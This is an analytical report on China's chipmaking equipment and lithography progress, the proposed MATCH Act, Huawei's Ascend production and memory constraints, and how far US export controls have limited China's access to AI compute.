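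Public records that Reuters checked show that two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in 2023 and that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. This fits with a report by Cheng, Li and Tabeta a year earlier, in which sources said SMEE was lending Yuliangsheng staff and technical help.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines to factories for testing. Five machines was the whole output planned for 2026, and The Information had reported only days earlier that production was beginning. Both reports could be true if Aishengna built the five as test machines, but the delivery needs better confirmation.

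Twenty-five machines in two years is a small number to call "mass production." JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that being able to make a few machines doesn't mean being able to make ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. But even mediocre machines would be valuable to China if foreign governments stopped ASML from selling or repairing DUV machines there.

SMEE showed new lithography machines in November 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking machines were domestic and that these machines were moving into volume production. A high share of Chinese parts protects SMEE from sanctions but does not show that the machines work well.

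China is further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype using parts from older ASML machines. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, although Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Triolo cites the Reuters report as an example of media coverage that is not entirely reliable.

According to CSIS, Chinese companies and local governments exaggerate their progress to win recognition and money from Beijing. Its example is Xizhi, an electron-beam machine that Hangzhou officials promoted as a milestone. Xizhi draws patterns point by point, so it is far too slow for mass-producing chips. The concern about exaggeration applies more to SMEE's claims than to Aishengna, which has no website and has announced nothing.

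### What the customs data miss

Chinese chipmakers meanwhile kept buying equipment from abroad. In April 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* used Chinese customs data to show where the equipment came from. Cheng (2026) confirms in a newsletter, *China's surging chip tool imports from south-east Asia*, that she and Li did the analysis.

Cheng Ting-Fang reported that China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the 2024 figure. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Yet the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 fiscal years.

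The difference arises because customs data record where a machine was shipped from, while company accounts record who sold it. Lam is expanding its factories in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. A machine that an American company ships to China from Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Malaysia in customs data and as the American company's revenue in its accounts. Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, attributed the rise in Southeast Asian shipments mainly to this expansion, so the rise isn't evidence of smuggling.

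The three countries' shipments add up to only about $11 billion, which leaves $8 billion unexplained. Some of that is probably servicing and spare parts, and some may be machines from American companies' factories in other countries. The fiscal years also don't match the calendar year. On the other hand, some of the machines from Singapore and Malaysia presumably come from companies that aren't American. The customs data show that production has moved, but they can't measure how much China depends on American companies.

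China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 29.1% in 2025 to about 16% in the first half of 2026. The fall isn't evidence that Chinese lithography machines were replacing ASML's, since hardly any Chinese ones were in use. Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled ASML's machines in earlier years, and sales to other countries may also have grown faster.

### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close gaps between US export controls and those of its allies. It would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict support for machines already there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The bill also covers components, which matter because Chinese toolmakers still buy many abroad. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official,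 told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese companies can often supply the parts that blacklisted Chinese toolmakers can no longer get from the US.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 in late April, after dropping a ban on one kind of etching tool. In July lawmakers moved three export-control measures, apparently including the MATCH Act, into the annual defense bill. Beijing objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

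The Dutch government also opposes the MATCH Act. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. In early December, Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own direct appeal, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) and its earlier report on the letter.

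As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed adding chip export bills to the defense package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott's approval as the last one needed for three such bills. But Congress had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear how much of the MATCH Act it would include.

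### Targets and results

In 2015 the Chinese government set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, as part of its "Made in China 2025" plan. No published estimate of China's self-sufficiency comes close to that goal. In 2026 thirteen industry executives proposed a new goal of 80% by 2030, along with a 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has spoken of reaching roughly 70% by 2028.

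Progress toward these goals is hard to follow because the estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | Year | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 2020 | Chips made in China by any company, as a share of the Chinese market | IC Insights, in Nikkei Asia |
| 5.9% | 2020 | The same, but only chips from companies with headquarters in China | IC Insights, in Nikkei Asia |
| 33% | 2024 | Chinese companies' share of domestic chip supply | Nikkei's sources, in TrendForce |
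| About 10% | About 2021 | Self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment | Bernstein, in Nikkei Asia |
| About 35% | 2026 | Share of equipment that Chinese factories buy at home | Tom's Hardware, original source not given |

The first figure includes foreign companies' factories in China and the 33% does not, so comparing them doesn't show that self-sufficiency doubled between 2020 and 2024. The 5.9% looks like a better starting point, but using it would mean the rate rose more than fivefold in four years, while IC Insights expected its broader measure to reach only 19.4% by 2025. The two sources probably define the market differently.

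The equipment figures also depend on what is counted. Suppose a factory buys 50 Chinese tools for $2 million each and 50 foreign ones for $10 million each. Chinese tools make up 50% of its purchases by number but only 17% by value. A figure for new plants will also be higher than one for all plants, because older plants mostly use foreign machines. A Chinese tool can also depend on foreign parts, as YMTC's auditors discovered.

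Even a reliable average would not show the most important gap. A factory that bought 95% of its tools in China still could not make chips if the other 5% were lithography machines it could not get.

### Did sanctions create the demand?

Triolo argues that without US controls, Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. He rejects the common claim that China has always aggressively pursued self-reliance in chips. He expects that by 2028 every new plant in China will be able to run with half its tools made locally, which he says was inconceivable in 2022.

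CSIS points out that the drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls, and that Beijing had already named lithography a strategic technology in a long-term science plan. Beijing also set its 70% target four years before the US blacklisted Huawei.

Beijing wanted domestic tools, but chipmakers wanted the machines that Samsung and Intel used. A manager at one chipmaker asked Nikkei Asia in 2021 who "would bother to use and try these local-made machines" when they might hurt quality. He said the threat of sanctions had changed that and given local toolmakers a chance to practice.

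Triolo puts the most weight on the October 2022 controls, but YMTC's audit suggests that the change began sooner. The audit started around 2019, the year the US blacklisted Huawei. YMTC could still buy American equipment freely then, but fear of sanctions was enough to make it look for local suppliers.

Naura's revenue grew from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Sanctions surely contributed, but so did state subsidies and a boom in factory construction, and nobody has separated these effects. Sanctions have helped Chinese suppliers much less in lithography. SMIC has badly needed a domestic supplier since 2019, when it failed to get its EUV machine, yet Chinese companies still have less than 5% of China's lithography market.

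## How far did export controls slow China's access to AI compute?

In Cheng and Li's December 2024 story on Huawei, Nikkei Asia concluded from its own analysis that export controls had "effectively thwarted" China's ability to make the most advanced chips. The controls had also sped up China's replacement of foreign suppliers in less advanced products, such as circuit boards, displays and batteries. AI compute, the capacity to train and run AI models, depends mostly on the advanced chips that China struggles to make.

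The story also quoted an analyst on each side. Martijn Rasser, managing director of the data company Datenna, called the controls "quite effective". He said Huawei could get good chips in small quantities, but its yields made them uneconomic. Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS expected China to work around the controls. She said a country with plenty of electricity can run many applications on larger, less advanced chips, and can improve its packaging and cooling. She agreed that this was "not economical" but thought it was good enough for China for now.

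The two agree about the cost but differ on how much it matters. Hmaidi is probably right that Beijing will pay it. The energy data firm ICIS projects that China will have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). But electricity only makes up for the inefficiency of chips that China already has, and if it takes seven Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, Huawei still has to get all seven made.

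### The plan for more wafers

In February 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. One of its two sources said China aimed to add another 500,000 by 2030. Nikkei Asia didn't say whether these figures are monthly or yearly.

Asia Business Daily's *Nikkei Asia* and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* both treat Nikkei's wafer figures as monthly. Neither had another source, but they are probably right. The industry usually counts wafers by the month, and a yearly figure would be hard to reconcile with Huawei's phone sales. At about 600 phone processors per wafer, 20,000 wafers a year could supply at most 12 million phones, even if every chip worked. Huawei sells tens of millions a year, according to the research group Epoch AI, and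 it also needs wafers for AI chips.

Estimates of current capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC alone could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Nikkei's sources may have counted finished wafers, while SemiAnalysis counted capacity. Even so, SemiAnalysis expected growth of about a third a year, far slower than the fivefold jump in Nikkei's report.

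The 2030 target looks even harder to reach. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. To meet the target, China would have to add more than a third of that in advanced chips alone. Hua Hong, which has just started 7 nm production, expects to make only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

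An executive at a foreign toolmaker that supplies SMIC told Nikkei that equipment restrictions made it hard to expand quickly. Other Nikkei sources thought that even a drastic increase would not meet China's own demand.

Central and local officials help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei receives the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon, and others such as Moore Threads and MetaX. A designer's sales depend partly on this allocation, so they are a poor guide to the quality of its chips.

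### From wafers to AI chips

The number of AI chips that come out of a wafer depends heavily on yield. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 mm² each. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of them. SMIC's actual yield on these dies is not public, so the yields in this illustration are assumptions:

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Accelerators per 1,000 wafers |
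|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 24 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 20,000 |
| 70% | 56 | 28,000 |

Unlike adding wafers, raising the yield doesn't require more lithography machines.

Huawei can also raise its yield by making the dies smaller. If defects fall randomly across the wafer, a common model is:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 chip, uses two dies of about 400 mm². A defect rate that spoils 70% of the 665 mm² dies would spoil only 52% of dies this size. About 143 fit on a wafer and 69 would work, enough for 34,500 accelerators per 1,000 wafers. Each accelerator contains 40% less silicon, but the area of working silicon per wafer rises by about 70%. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging could let Chinese companies produce large volumes at reasonable yields.

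Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, 430,000 of them 910Cs and the rest 950s. At the yields above (30% for the large dies and 48% for the small ones), that would take about 67,000 wafers, or fewer than 6,000 a month. This is well below even Nikkei's low figure for China's output, although phone processors and other companies' chips need wafers too.

SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting production of Huawei's Ascend chips. Nikkei Asia still described a shortage of advanced capacity as a key bottleneck for China's AI industry. Both could be right, since SMIC supplies Huawei first and may not have enough wafers for other companies.

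### Memory and packaging

A finished accelerator also needs memory. The 910C uses 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory, or eight of the 16 GB stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled. If Huawei had enough dies for 12,000 accelerators but only 32,000 stacks, it could assemble only 4,000. If 80% of those survived packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumes, it would have 3,200. The failed packages would also waste good dies and scarce memory.

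Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the American ban on HBM took effect, Epoch AI estimates, and this supply should run out in 2026. Huawei is replacing it with a mix of sources:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
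| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips would have no HBM. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of calculation on each piece of data. It is less suited to writing the answer, because the chip then has to keep rereading the model from memory.

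The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as November 2026, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. The smuggling figures are even weaker, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative.

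Packaging probably limits China's AI chip production less than memory does. Huawei's partner SJ Semiconductor was still far smaller than TSMC in late 2024, but China has several large packaging companies with decades of experience. They can still import many of the tools they need.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak calculation speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million chips comes to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

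Chinese designers other than Huawei add little compute. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-designed chips. If the same ratio holds in 2026, all Chinese designers, including Huawei, will together produce about 5% as much compute as Nvidia.

The measure leaves out memory and software. Huawei does better on memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, it would ship memory bandwidth equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so customers generally get closer to its chips' theoretical speed.

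Huawei also tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its next system links up to 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors. But data moving between distant chips in Huawei's system has to pass through shared connections, which can slow it down.

*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT launch forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised yearly upgrades through 2029. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), and an earlier launch does little to fix a shortage of memory.

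Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. The first Ascend to use Huawei's stacking method, LogicFolding, should follow in 2030.

### The rules on Nvidia chips

Washington has loosened its rules on selling Nvidia chips to China and tightened those on renting them out abroad. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would review sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, one of which caps the total performance of the exported chips at half that of the chips shipped to customers in the US.

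Few H200s arrived at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the office, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting them. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing had begun issuing its own import licenses case by case. Each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

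Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips. The US required a license to sell them these chips, even in other countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May guidance, but not for them to use chips that someone else owned. On November 16, 2026, Washington moved to close this gap by requiring exporters to get a license to supply any overseas data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The rule takes effect in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

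The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are for American companies' data centers. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). This exemption could be large, depending on how officials apply it, because Alibaba and ByteDance are in those businesses and also develop AI.

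Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days after the announcement but did not resolve the dispute over AI chips.

### How much compute can China use?

Chinese companies supplied 41% of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Nvidia supplied 55%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Some analysts expect the domestic share to reach 90%. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that his company's share had fallen to zero.

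China can have a high domestic share of AI chips and still be short of compute. Suppose it buys 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones in one year, then 45 domestic chips and 5 foreign ones in the next. The domestic share rises from 40% to 90%, but the total number of chips falls by half. If the foreign chips were faster, the compute it buys falls by more than half.

China's chip production is growing. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. But the rest of the world is buying chips faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time.

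ChinaTalk tried to count everything that Chinese companies can use, including chips they don't own:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented overseas | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

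That is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk uses as the world total. It is much more than Epoch AI's 5%, mainly because the two figures cover different things. Legal imports and Huawei's chips alone would come to just under 6%.

The smuggling and rental figures could be far off. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single case, in which prosecutors alleged that executives at the server maker Supermicro had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk also doubts that rented chips are much use for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data overseas. But AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies have trained models in data centers like those in Thailand and Malaysia. If so, the November rule threatens more than a third of China's compute.

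Even the Chinese-designed chips relied on foreign manufacturing. Epoch AI says Huawei got about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, and put many of the dies in the 910C. Huawei's 2025 output therefore overstates what SMIC could make.

The largest training runs need many chips in one place, and China also has less computing capacity concentrated this way. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

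### The effect on AI models

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Export controls can therefore slow a developer even when it nominally has enough domestic chips.

Better algorithms can offset some of the chip shortage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that the shortage probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers have since published. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, 2.8 million H100-equivalents can do the work that used to take 5.6 million. But American companies can use published methods too, and they have more chips to run them on, so these methods improve Chinese models without necessarily closing the gap.

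A shortage of compute may also be hard to see in a finished model, because a company can put most of its chips into one good training run, leaving fewer for experiments and serving customers.

### Slower than what?

Estimates of the delay depend on what would have happened without the controls. Huawei had 5 nm phone chips from TSMC in 2020, and SMIC's best process still fell short of that in late 2025. By this measure, the controls have set Huawei back at least five years, assuming it would otherwise have kept its access to TSMC. But in that case, SMIC would have had fewer orders and less reason to develop 7 nm chips so quickly.

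Epoch AI finds that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, based on when the two companies reach similar performance. This gap doesn't measure the effect of export controls, because Huawei might have trailed Nvidia without them. Epoch AI's 1% figure assumes that Huawei gets no stockpiled or smuggled HBM. In another scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028 and still produces only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

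The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that if the US relaxed its controls and sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, those chips would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That is also more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China can use today. This is a strong argument that American sales could matter a great deal, but this depends on Beijing letting the chips in.
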